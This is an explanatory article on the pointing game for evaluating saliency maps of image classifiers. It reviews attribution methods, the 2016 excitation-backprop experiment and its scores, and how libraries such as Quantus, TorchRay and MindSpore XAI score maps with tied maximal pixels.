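# The pointing game for evaluating visual explanations, and how to score tied maximal pixels

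## What an attribution map is and what the pointing game asks of it

The pointing game is a test of visual explanations for image classifiers, the programs that assign a picture to categories such as "dog" or "bicycle". Each explanation is a heatmap over the picture, and the test checks whether the hottest pixel lies on the object in question. Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the test in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) to compare their own explanation method, excitation backpropagation, with older ones. The test is still routinely used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports pointing-game scores for heatmaps on brain scans and everyday photographs, and *READ* (2026) applies the test to 4,645 annotated video frames.

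### From class scores to attribution maps

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, and computes a score for each category, or class, it has learned. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "bicycle" become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Neither the scores nor the probabilities indicate which part of the image produced them.

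An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is an array that gives each image location a number for its contribution to one chosen output. The same picture therefore has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The map also depends on whether that output is the class's score or its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the raw score, because a fall in the scores of other classes can be enough to raise a class's probability. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain the probability.

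Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute such maps, and the results often conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. Each method ranked the input features by importance, and the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually makes little sense, because each method uses its own mathematical definition of importance.

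Looking at the maps does not settle the matter either. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer. The network could no longer classify, but some popular methods still produced maps that showed the object's outline and looked as convincing as those from the intact network.

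Attribution maps are hard to test because nobody can supply the correct map for comparison. The evidence a classifier relies on is internal to it and need not coincide with the object a person sees. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built an example of this. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose, so a correct attribution map for this classifier marks the snow.

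People can supply the location of the object, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explicitly use as a proxy. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, class the pointing game among the "alignment" metrics, which compare a map with something people already know about the picture. Their other category, "performance" metrics, measures how the model's output changes when the pixels that a map ranks highly are altered. They also distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect. The pointing game measures plausibility directly, but it measures faithfulness only to the extent that the model relies on the object.

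### Five kinds of map

Attribution methods differ in the resolution of their maps and in whether the values can be negative. Both properties affect where the highest value lies and how many pixels share it.

Input gradients are the oldest kind of attribution map relevant here. Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each number in the image, which is how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. For a colour pixel, they keep the largest absolute value of its three derivatives, so each pixel gets one non-negative number. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes these maps as noisy.

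Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes a network's output score backwards through its layers to the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each unit passes its share of the score to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. A positive pixel value is evidence for the class, and a negative value is evidence against it. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, the LRP heatmaps run from −1 to 1, with blue for pixels that contradict the class and red for pixels that favour it.

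Class activation maps (CAM) use the late layers of a convolutional network. Such a layer holds a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, add the feature maps together, each multiplied by the weight that the classifier gives it for the class:

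M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

Here fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at grid position (x, y), and wₖ is the map's weight. Both the weights and the sum can be negative. The method works only for certain network designs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction in *Grad-CAM* by taking the weights from averaged gradients. They also set every negative sum to zero, reasoning that those positions probably belong to other classes in the picture. Both methods produce only one value per grid cell, so no choice of weights can recover finer detail.

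Superpixel methods first divide the image into groups of adjacent, similar pixels. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the usual algorithm, SLIC, which clusters pixels by both colour and position. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, then greys out random selections of superpixels, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model with one weight per superpixel. KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), fits a similar model but weights the samples so that the results approximate Shapley values from game theory. A superpixel's Shapley value is the change in output from adding it to the image, averaged over every order in which the superpixels could be added. Both methods can return negative values. To draw the heatmap, LIME gives every pixel the value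 of its superpixel, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes.

The last kind of map is for vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and pass information between them. Attention weights set how much each patch draws on every other. Attention rollout combines these weights across the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. It is one of the three attention-based maps in *Playing the network backward* (2026), which tests two new attribution methods against most of those described here. Attention weights come from a softmax, so a map that combines only these weights cannot have negative values.

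The table gives these differences in pixels for a 224 × 224 image, a common input size. The grid sizes are those that Zhou and colleagues give for CAM on GoogLeNet and Selvaraju and colleagues give for Grad-CAM on VGG, both widely used networks. The 80 superpixels and the transformer, ViT-B/16, are the ones used in *Playing the network backward*.

| Map | Separate values | Pixels per value | Can values be negative? |
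|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 50,176 | 1 | Not after taking absolute values |
| LRP | 50,176 | 1 | Yes |
| CAM on GoogLeNet | 49 (7 × 7) | 1,024 | Yes |
| Grad-CAM on VGG | 196 (14 × 14) | 256 | No |
| LIME or KernelSHAP | about 80 | about 627 on average | Yes |
| Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 | 196 (14 × 14) | 256 | No |

Whether a coarse grid leaves large blocks of equal pixels depends on how software enlarges it to the size of the image. Copying each value across its cell gives every pixel in the cell the same value. Bilinear interpolation, the usual treatment for Grad-CAM, gives each pixel a blend of the nearest cell values, and the peak then generally shrinks to one pixel or a few. Superpixel maps are already at full size when the method fills them in, and every pixel of the top superpixel has exactly the same value.

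### Masks, hits and misses

The pointing game requires images on which people have marked the objects. Some datasets provide an outline of each object, and others provide a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object. Zhang and colleagues used boxes for PASCAL VOC07 and outlines for COCO. In either case, the object mask is the set of pixels inside the annotation. If a picture shows three dogs, the mask for "dog" includes all three.

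The evaluator tells the explanation method which class to explain, using the human label, so a map for "dog" exists even where the classifier itself would have answered "cat". A mistake in classification does not count against the map as such. The evaluator then looks for the highest value. Write aᵢ for the value of the map at pixel i. The maximal set is every pixel that reaches the top value:

M(a) = {i : aᵢ = maxⱼ aⱼ}

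When the set has one member, that pixel is the peak. The map scores a hit if the peak lies on the object mask and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for a class is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses, and the overall score is the mean accuracy over the classes. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still gives this definition, with a bounding box as the mask.

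Take an image of only 20 pixels, with the object mask in bold:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **3** | **5** | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | **4** | **8** | 3 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The highest value is the 8 in row 3, column 3. It lies on the object, so the map scores a hit. Changing the 0 in the top right corner to a 9 moves the highest value to that corner, and the map scores a miss, although the other 19 values stay the same.

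The result can also depend on the shape of the annotation. Suppose the object covers only three of the bold pixels, and the one with the 8 is background visible through a gap. The bounding box around those three pixels is still the full bold square, so the original map would score a hit against the box but a miss against the object's outline.

### What the bare rule leaves open

These examples are easy to score because each has one highest pixel, no negative values and a peak clearly on or off the mask. Real maps often lack one of these properties. Zhang and colleagues count a hit when "the maximum point lies on one of the annotated instances", which leaves three choices to whoever writes the scoring program.

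One question is how to score ties. If the top right corner has an 8 instead of a 9, the maximal set has two pixels, one on the object and one off it. A program may count this as a hit, a miss or something in between.

The score also depends on how the program treats negative values. If the corner value is −9 and the program compares signed values, the peak is the 8 and the map scores a hit. If the program takes absolute values first, the corner becomes 9 and the same map scores a miss. For LRP, taking absolute values can place the peak at the strongest evidence against the class.

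The remaining choice is how close to the object a point must be to count as a hit. Zhang and colleagues extended the annotated region by 15 pixels to accommodate CAM, whose maps in their experiment were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. If that side is 224 pixels long, each cell is 32 pixels wide, so the tolerance is a little under half a cell. Without it, a cell that straddles the edge of an object can produce a miss even though much of the cell lies on the object.

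## The 2016 experiment that introduced the pointing game

Zhang and colleagues developed the pointing game to test whether a map for one class marks that class's object when the picture contains several others. They used it to compare two versions of excitation backpropagation, one plain and one "contrastive", with four older methods. The contrastive version scored highest, partly because of how it computes a map and partly because of how the game scores maps.

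### From winner-take-all to winning probabilities

The method began with the Selective Tuning model, a theory of human vision. The model explains how a person looking for a cup on a crowded table attends to some parts of the scene and ignores others. It treats this as a winner-take-all process, which Tsotsos (2005) describes as running from the top down and from coarse to fine. In a layered network, the process starts at a chosen output unit, selects the units below that matter most to it, and repeats this from layer to layer. Each unit is either selected or not, so the resulting map contains only ones and zeros.

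Such a map cannot show that one winning location matters more than another, so Zhang and colleagues made the selection random. A walk starts at an output unit, such as the one for "elephant", moves to one of that unit's inputs, then to one of that input's own inputs, and so on down the network. At each step, the walk is more likely to move to an input that contributes more. The map's value at a location is the probability that the walk passes through it, which Zhang and colleagues call the marginal winning probability. The method calculates these probabilities exactly, without simulating any walks.

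The calculation rests on two assumptions. One is that a unit's response is never negative, which holds for most modern convolutional networks because their units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The other is that a unit responds more strongly the more confidently it detects its visual feature. Zhang and colleagues call a connection excitatory if its weight is zero or positive, and inhibitory if its weight is negative. The walk uses only excitatory connections. If the walk is at unit aᵢ, the probability that it moves next to the input aⱼ is given by the paper's equation 4:

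P(aⱼ | aᵢ) = Zᵢ âⱼ wⱼᵢ if wⱼᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here âⱼ is the response of the input and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection. The factor Zᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of the products âⱼwⱼᵢ with non-negative weights, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If that sum is zero, Zᵢ is zero.

Suppose the output unit for "elephant" has three inputs with responses 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.5, 1 and −1. The products are 1, 1 and −3. The negative product is set to zero and the other two are divided by their sum, 2, so the winning probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Without a bias term, the unit's score is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. The third input affects the score more than the other two together, but its winning probability is 0 because it lowers the score.

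### The pass through the layers

A unit lower down can receive probability from several units above it. Its marginal winning probability is the sum over all of them:

P(aⱼ) = Σᵢ P(aⱼ | aᵢ) P(aᵢ)

To continue the example, let the layer below have just two units, one for the left half of the picture and one for the right. Suppose equation 4 gives the first input a probability of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, the second input 0.4 and 0.6, and the third 0.1 and 0.9. The left half then receives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and the right half receives 0.4, so the map for "elephant" peaks on the left.

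For a whole layer, the program does this in five steps:

1. Set all negative weights to zero.
2. Run the layer forwards with the remaining weights.
3. Divide each upper unit's winning probability by its result from step 2.
4. Send these quotients back down through the same weights.
5. Multiply what arrives at each lower unit by that unit's response.

For the "elephant" unit, step 2 gives 2, step 3 gives 0.5, step 4 gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0, and step 5 gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 again.

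ReLU layers and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, pass the probabilities down unchanged, because each unit has only one input that can receive its probability. The pass stops at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the pixels, because the networks first subtract the average colour from each image, which can make pixel values negative. At that layer, the method adds the probabilities across all the feature maps at each grid position to give a single coarse map.

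The propagation rule is also a special case of layer-wise relevance propagation. Its general rule has two parameters, α for positive contributions and β for negative ones, where α − β = 1. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that α = 1 and β = 0 give the excitation backpropagation rule, also called the z⁺ rule, if the responses are non-negative. They recommend α = 2 and β = 1 for a wide range of networks, and those settings produce both negative and positive values.

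LRP is one of the competing methods in the results below. Zhang and colleagues ran it with software from LRP's own authors but do not state the settings, which can make a difference. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one network, CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. The 2016 LRP scores therefore apply only to one unstated variant, read at the pixel level.

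### Subtracting the map for "not an elephant"

When a picture contains several objects, the plain version can highlight the wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, saw the same problem when they applied the z⁺ rule to three networks. The maps for an image's three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten randomly chosen classes.

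Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain why in *When Explanations Lie*. Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the current values by a matrix without negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class then changes only the overall scale of the map, so the map peaks in the same place for every class.

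As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues give each output unit an imaginary dual whose weights have the opposite signs. The dual of the "elephant" unit stands for "not an elephant". The method computes a map for each of the two and subtracts the dual's map from the original, which largely cancels out locations that support both.

In the worked example, the dual unit has weights −0.5, −1 and 1, and its products are −1, −1 and 3. Only the third is positive, so the dual's winning probabilities are 0, 0 and 1. The whole calculation then looks like this:

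| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elephant" unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dual unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Contrastive map | | | | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row replaces negative values with zero, as the paper prescribes. The plain map was slightly stronger in the left half, and the contrastive map is nonzero only there. The right half is now zero partly because the contrastive map uses the evidence against "elephant", which the plain map left out.

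Marginal winning probabilities are a linear function of the values at the top, so the method can subtract one set of values from the other after the first layer and propagate the differences 0.5, 0.5 and −1 down in a single pass. Each map normally sums to 1, so their difference sums to 0 and must be positive somewhere unless the maps are identical. If they are identical, the difference is zero everywhere and every pixel belongs to the maximal set.

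Sixt and colleagues agree that the subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but say the underlying problem remains because only the last layer gains negative entries. In a network with more fully connected layers below that one, the maps could again become nearly the same for every class.

### The protocol

Zhang and colleagues used the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07 and the 40,137 validation images of COCO. COCO has 80 classes and is harder because many of its images show objects of several classes. They used its human labels as cues for about 116,000 maps, nearly three per image.

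The researchers tested three networks of different depth and structure: CNN-S (an improved version of the early network AlexNet), VGG16 and GoogLeNet. All three were already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each dataset, the researchers retrained only the output layer, using a loss function that allows several labels per picture. They did not try to build the best possible classifier, since classification errors don't affect the game's score.

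The competing methods were input gradients, LRP, CAM and deconvolution, an older backward pass that discards negative signals at each ReLU layer. For gradients and deconvolution, each pixel's score was the largest absolute value over the colour channels. CAM was run only on GoogLeNet, the only one of the three networks with a suitable design. LRP was not run on VGG16 because the available software took up to 30 seconds per map, or more than 950 hours for COCO.

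Before scoring the maps, "Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" resized each picture so that its shorter side was 224 pixels. It took the excitation maps from a different layer in each network, chosen on a separate set of images, and enlarged them by bicubic interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between grid points. It blurred the gradient, deconvolution and LRP maps, which tend to be sparse and noisy, with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 2% of the picture's longer side, or about 7 pixels for a 224 × 335 picture. After such a blur, the maximum usually falls in a cluster of fairly bright pixels on the object rather than on a single bright pixel in the background. The blur improved these methods' scores slightly.

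The 15-pixel tolerance, introduced for CAM's coarse maps, applied to every other method too. It helps most with small objects. A square object 30 pixels wide covers 900 pixels, and a 15-pixel margin on each side enlarges the target to 3,600. Later work has not always used the same margin. TorchRay, Facebook Research's software package, counts a hit if the peak lies within 15 pixels of the object, according to its documentation. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes a circle 15 pixels in diameter around the peak, a tolerance of only 7.5 pixels.

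The final score averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. This average can be misleading for small samples. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) reports that TorchRay gives a class 0% if it does not occur in the sample. If a sample of COCO pictures contained only 60 of the 80 classes, a method that never missed would get 75%.

Zhang and colleagues also recognised that the game is trivial when one large object fills the picture, so they reported a second score for a difficult subset. For each class, this subset contains the pictures where objects of that class together cover less than a quarter of the area and at least one other class appears.

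### The scores and the image centre

The experiment included a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. The table gives the results as percentages, with the score for all pictures before the slash and the score for the difficult subset after it.

| Dataset and network | Image centre | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP | CAM | Excitation, plain | Excitation, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
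| VOC07, CNN-S | 69.5 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 45.9 | 68.1 / 41.3 | – | 73.7 / 52.9 | 78.7 / 61.7 |
| VOC07, VGG16 | 69.5 / 42.6 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 75.5 / 52.8 | – | – | 76.9 / 55.1 | 80.0 / 66.8 |
| VOC07, GoogLeNet | 69.5 / 42.6 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 72.8 / 50.2 | 80.8 / 61.9 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 85.1 / 72.3 |
| COCO, CNN-S | 27.7 / 19.4 | 38.7 / 30.1 | 36.4 / 28.4 | 32.5 / 24.0 | – | 35.0 / 27.7 | 43.0 / 37.0 |
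| COCO, VGG16 | 27.7 / 19.4 | 37.1 / 30.7 | 38.6 / 30.8 | – | – | 39.5 / 32.5 | 49.6 / 44.2 |
| COCO, GoogLeNet | 27.7 / 19.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 | 35.7 / 27.9 | 40.2 / 32.7 | 41.6 / 35.0 | 43.6 / 37.1 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC07, without using the network or the image. It scores this high because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph, and VOC07's bounding boxes include some background around it. On COCO the same method scores 27.7%, because pictures there contain almost three classes on average, and a fixed point can seldom fall inside the outlines of several classes at once.

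A score of 70% on VOC07 is therefore unimpressive, although it might look respectable without the centre baseline for comparison. LRP on CNN-S scored 68.1%, which is lower than the score for always pointing at the image centre. On the difficult subset, it scored 41.3% against 42.6% for the centre baseline. The VOC07 result does not prove that the LRP maps carried no information about the object. On COCO, LRP on the same kind of network beat the centre baseline by almost five points.

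The best-scoring method, contrastive excitation backpropagation on GoogLeNet, scored 85.1% on VOC07. This is 15.6 points above the centre baseline, or about half of the 30.5-point gap between the baseline and a perfect score. On COCO it scored 53.8% and closed 36% of the gap. These proportions are almost the same on the difficult subsets. The contrastive map also beat every other method on 69 of COCO's 80 classes, and did especially well on small objects such as ties and remote controls.

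Its lead varied. On VOC07 with CNN-S, it beat the gradient by only 0.1 points over all pictures, but by 1.9 on the difficult subset. The plain version, without the subtraction, did worse than the gradient on CNN-S in both datasets, so most of the method's success in the pointing game comes from the subtraction.

A further experiment on the difficult VOC07 pictures, again with GoogLeNet, supports this. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of subtraction to deconvolution, its score rose from 49.4% to 67.7%, well above the 60.4% of plain excitation backpropagation. The subtraction did not help CAM, whose peak stayed where it was, or the gradient map, which it reduced to zeros. The subtraction also depends on the normalising factor Zᵢ. Without that factor, the contrastive score fell from 72.3% to 41.6%, slightly below the score for the image centre. Normalising the two finished maps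 before subtraction raised it only to 58.1%.

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the experiment with new software and closely reproduced its main scores. On VGG16 and VOC07, the contrastive map scored 79.9% over all pictures and 66.5% on the difficult subset, both within 0.3 points of the original. Grad-CAM, which was not part of the 2016 comparison, scored higher on the same network, at 86.6% and 74.0%. On ResNet50, a newer network, the contrastive map scored 90.7% over all VOC07 pictures and Grad-CAM scored 90.4%.

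The centre baseline and the difficult subset also remain in use, for instance in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). Gu and colleagues found that the centre baseline scores surprisingly well on ImageNet too, so they changed the game. They kept only the strongest pixels in each map, up to a chosen share of the map's total value, and counted a hit if all of these pixels lay inside the bounding box.

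### What the game rewards

Zhang and colleagues argue for their test on three grounds. It does not require a map to cover a whole object, it does not take the classifier's accuracy into account, and it needs very little processing of the maps, which makes it fairer to methods whose maps look quite different. In their view, the game therefore measures only a map's "spatial selectiveness", meaning how well the map separates the target from everything else.

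The argument about processing is only partly convincing. The game has no threshold to tune, unlike tests that turn the map into a region. But the authors tuned the layer at which they read their own maps, and they blurred some of the other maps because it raised the scores. Each score in the table therefore reflects both the map and how it was processed.

The first argument is stronger, as another experiment in the same paper shows. The task was to draw a box around the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each map, the authors kept the pixels above a threshold and drew the smallest box that contained them. They set the threshold as a multiple of the map's mean value and picked the best multiple for each method on separate images. A box counted as an error unless its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

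The contrastive map, which had scored highest in the pointing game, failed on 57.0% of the pictures. Only LRP did worse, at 57.8%. The plain map had the lowest failure rate, at 38.7%. Gradients and deconvolution both failed on 41.6%, and CAM on 48.1%.

According to the 2016 paper, the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object. Suppose the true box around a dog is 100 pixels square and the map highlights only the head, giving a box 50 pixels square. The overlap is a quarter of the combined area, so the box counts as an error. In the pointing game, the same map scores a hit because its peak is on the dog. The better version of the method therefore depends on whether the user needs one reliable point or the whole object.

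The contrastive map can also score lower than the plain map in the pointing game. Bargal and colleagues ran the game on about 3,000 videos of human actions, with boxes around the people performing them. When they treated each frame as a separate picture, the plain map scored 55.8% and the contrastive map 37.0%. The contrastive map for surfing highlighted the waves, and the one for a basketball dunk highlighted the hoop. Waves and a hoop distinguish these actions from others better than a standing person does, but they lie outside the boxes.

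In the 2016 experiment, the map for "sink" peaked on the tap in one picture with a sink, and the map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles in another picture. Zhang and colleagues class both as failures and explain that the objects often appear together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the peak accurately showed what it used, even though the game counted a miss.

### One maximum point

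Section 4.1 of the paper uses "the maximum point" of each map and has no rule for ties. The missing rule probably affected few of the 2016 scores, because two pixels rarely share exactly the same highest value after interpolation and blurring.

Some maps have no single maximum point. The original winner-take-all process, with its ones and zeros, would have given every winning location the same top value. The 2019 paper on extremal perturbations reports a similar problem. Its method looks for the region of a given size that best preserves the network's score for the class, and the result is a nearly binary mask with "no well defined maximum point". To create a peak for the pointing game, the method added together masks of four different sizes for each picture and blurred the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9% of the picture's shorter side. On a side of 224 pixels that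 is about 20 pixels, three times the blur that Zhang and colleagues applied to a typical gradient map.

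## How software scores a map with several maximal pixels

Ties also occur in maps that are far from binary. A LIME or KernelSHAP map often has more than a thousand maximal pixels, and an attention map enlarged by copying has at least 256. The scoring program needs a rule for these ties only when some of the maximal pixels lie on the object and others lie off it.

The any-pixel rule scores a hit if at least one maximal pixel lies on the object. The first-pixel rule counts only the maximal pixel that comes first in the array's storage order. The random-pixel rule gives the chance that a maximal pixel drawn at random lies on the object, which equals the share of maximal pixels on the object. Software libraries apply different rules, and their descriptions of the pointing game often omit which one they use.

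### The rules in existing code

Quantus, a Python toolkit with more than 30 metrics for testing explanations, uses the any-pixel rule. Its pointing game scores a hit if any pixel with exactly the highest value in the map is inside the mask. Its short description of the metric mentions only the highest-scored attribution, so users have to read the code to learn how it handles ties.

MindSpore XAI, a library from Huawei, uses the first-pixel rule. It joins the rows of the map into one list, from top to bottom, and calls argmax, a function from the numerical library NumPy that returns the position of the largest value. If that value occurs more than once, argmax returns the first occurrence, according to NumPy's documentation. The program therefore picks the leftmost maximal pixel in the highest row that contains one. This seems to be a by-product of argmax rather than a decision about ties,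 since the library's description refers simply to "the max point".

The same function breaks ties in xaitimesynth's *Metrics*, a module for explanations of time series, where it picks the earliest maximal value. If ten consecutive time steps share the top value, only the first determines the score.

Facebook's TorchRay has no tie rule. Its scoring function takes the object mask and a single point, which the user must first get from the map, "usually by finding the maximizer of the saliency map". A user who does this with *torch.argmax*, from the PyTorch library on which TorchRay runs, now gets the first-pixel rule, because the function is documented to return the index of the first maximal value.

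Older versions of PyTorch's argmax did not always return the first maximum. In a forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values*, a user of PyTorch 1.6.0 reported that argmax returned the last position in a list of four zeros. Another user recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. The choice can also depend on the hardware. MindSpore's own argmax may not return the first occurrence on Huawei's Ascend processors. MindSpore XAI avoids this problem by converting the map to a NumPy array first. Other scoring programs may score the same tied map differently after a software update or on another machine.

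### The 15-pixel disc

Once TorchRay has its point, it draws a disc around it and scores a hit if the disc and the object mask share at least one pixel. If the point is at column u₀ and row v₀, the disc contains every pixel (u, v) for which

(u − u₀)² + (v − v₀)² < 15²

The inequality is strict, so an object that begins 14 pixels to the right of the point counts as a hit, and one that begins 15 pixels to the right counts as a miss. An object pixel 10 columns and 11 rows away is inside the disc because 100 + 121 = 221, which is less than 225, while one 11 columns and 11 rows away is outside because the sum is 242. A complete disc contains 697 pixels, or 1.4% of a 224 × 224 image.

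The disc reduces the effect of ties but does not remove it. Suppose the maximal set is a square of 25 × 25 pixels, about the size of an average superpixel, and only its rightmost column lies on a tall object. The random-pixel score is 1/25, or 0.04, without the disc and 0.6 with it, because the 15 rightmost columns are then close enough to count. With or without the disc, the first-pixel rule gives a miss, since the top left pixel is 24 columns from the object, and the any-pixel rule gives a hit.

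MindSpore XAI uses the same disc, although its documentation describes a hit as a maximum inside the bounding box. It also appears to draw the disc in the wrong place. The code passes the row distances to NumPy's meshgrid function before the column distances, but by default meshgrid treats its first argument as the horizontal direction. The disc for a peak in row 50 and column 150 is therefore centred on row 150 and column 50. The swap hardly moves the disc for peaks near the diagonal from top left to bottom right, but elsewhere it can turn a hit into a miss or a miss into a hit, even for maps without ties. If the image is not square, the disc and mask arrays have different shapes and the program stops with an error.

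### A worked example

The following map has 10 × 10 pixels. Its value is 1 in a block of 20 pixels and 0 elsewhere, and the object mask is in bold.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 |
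| Row 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| Row 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| Row 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 |
| Row 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

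The example can't use the 15-pixel tolerance because the image's opposite corners are only 12.7 pixels apart. A 15-pixel disc would cover the whole image, so every point would score a hit.

Four of the 20 maximal pixels lie on the object, all in column 5. The any-pixel rule counts this as a hit, so the score is 1. The random-pixel score is 4/20 = 0.2. The first maximal pixel in storage order is in row 3, column 1, which is background, so the first-pixel score is 0.

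Flipping the finished map and the mask together from left to right moves the block to columns 6 to 10 and the object to columns 2 to 6. They still overlap in four pixels, so the any-pixel and random-pixel scores stay the same. But the first maximal pixel is now in row 3, column 6, which is on the object, so the first-pixel score changes from 0 to 1.

A constant map has the same value at all 100 pixels, so it contains no information about where the object is. Every pixel is maximal, and 25 of them lie on the object. The any-pixel score is 1, the random-pixel score is 0.25, and the first-pixel score is 0 because the top left corner is background.

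| Map | Any-pixel rule | Random-pixel rule | First-pixel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied block | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tied block, flipped left to right | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Constant map | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Constant maps can occur in practice. Grad-CAM replaces negative sums with zero, so the whole map is zero if the sum is negative at every grid position. The contrastive subtraction in the 2016 experiment also reduced gradient maps to zeros. Under the any-pixel rule, a method that produced only blank maps would get a perfect overall score, compared with 85.1% for the best method in that experiment. Under the random-pixel rule, each blank map would score the share of the picture that the object covers. The first-pixel rule would give a hit only if the object reached the top left corner, or came within 15 pixels of it if the program used the disc.

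### Why the any-pixel score is never lower

The any-pixel score of a map can never be lower than its random-pixel score. Let n be the number of pixels in the maximal set and k the number of them that lie on the object. The random-pixel score is then k/n, and there are two cases:

- If k = 0, no maximal pixel lies on the object, and both scores are 0.
- If k is at least 1, the any-pixel score is 1. The random-pixel score is at most 1, because k cannot be larger than n.

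In the second case the difference is 1 − k/n. It is zero when all the maximal pixels lie on the object and largest when only one does. For a superpixel of 627 pixels that touches the object at a single pixel, the any-pixel score is 1 and the random-pixel score is about 0.0016. Since the inequality holds for every map, it also holds for any average over maps or classes. The any-pixel rule can therefore raise a method's overall score but never lower it, and the score stays the same if every map has a single maximal pixel.

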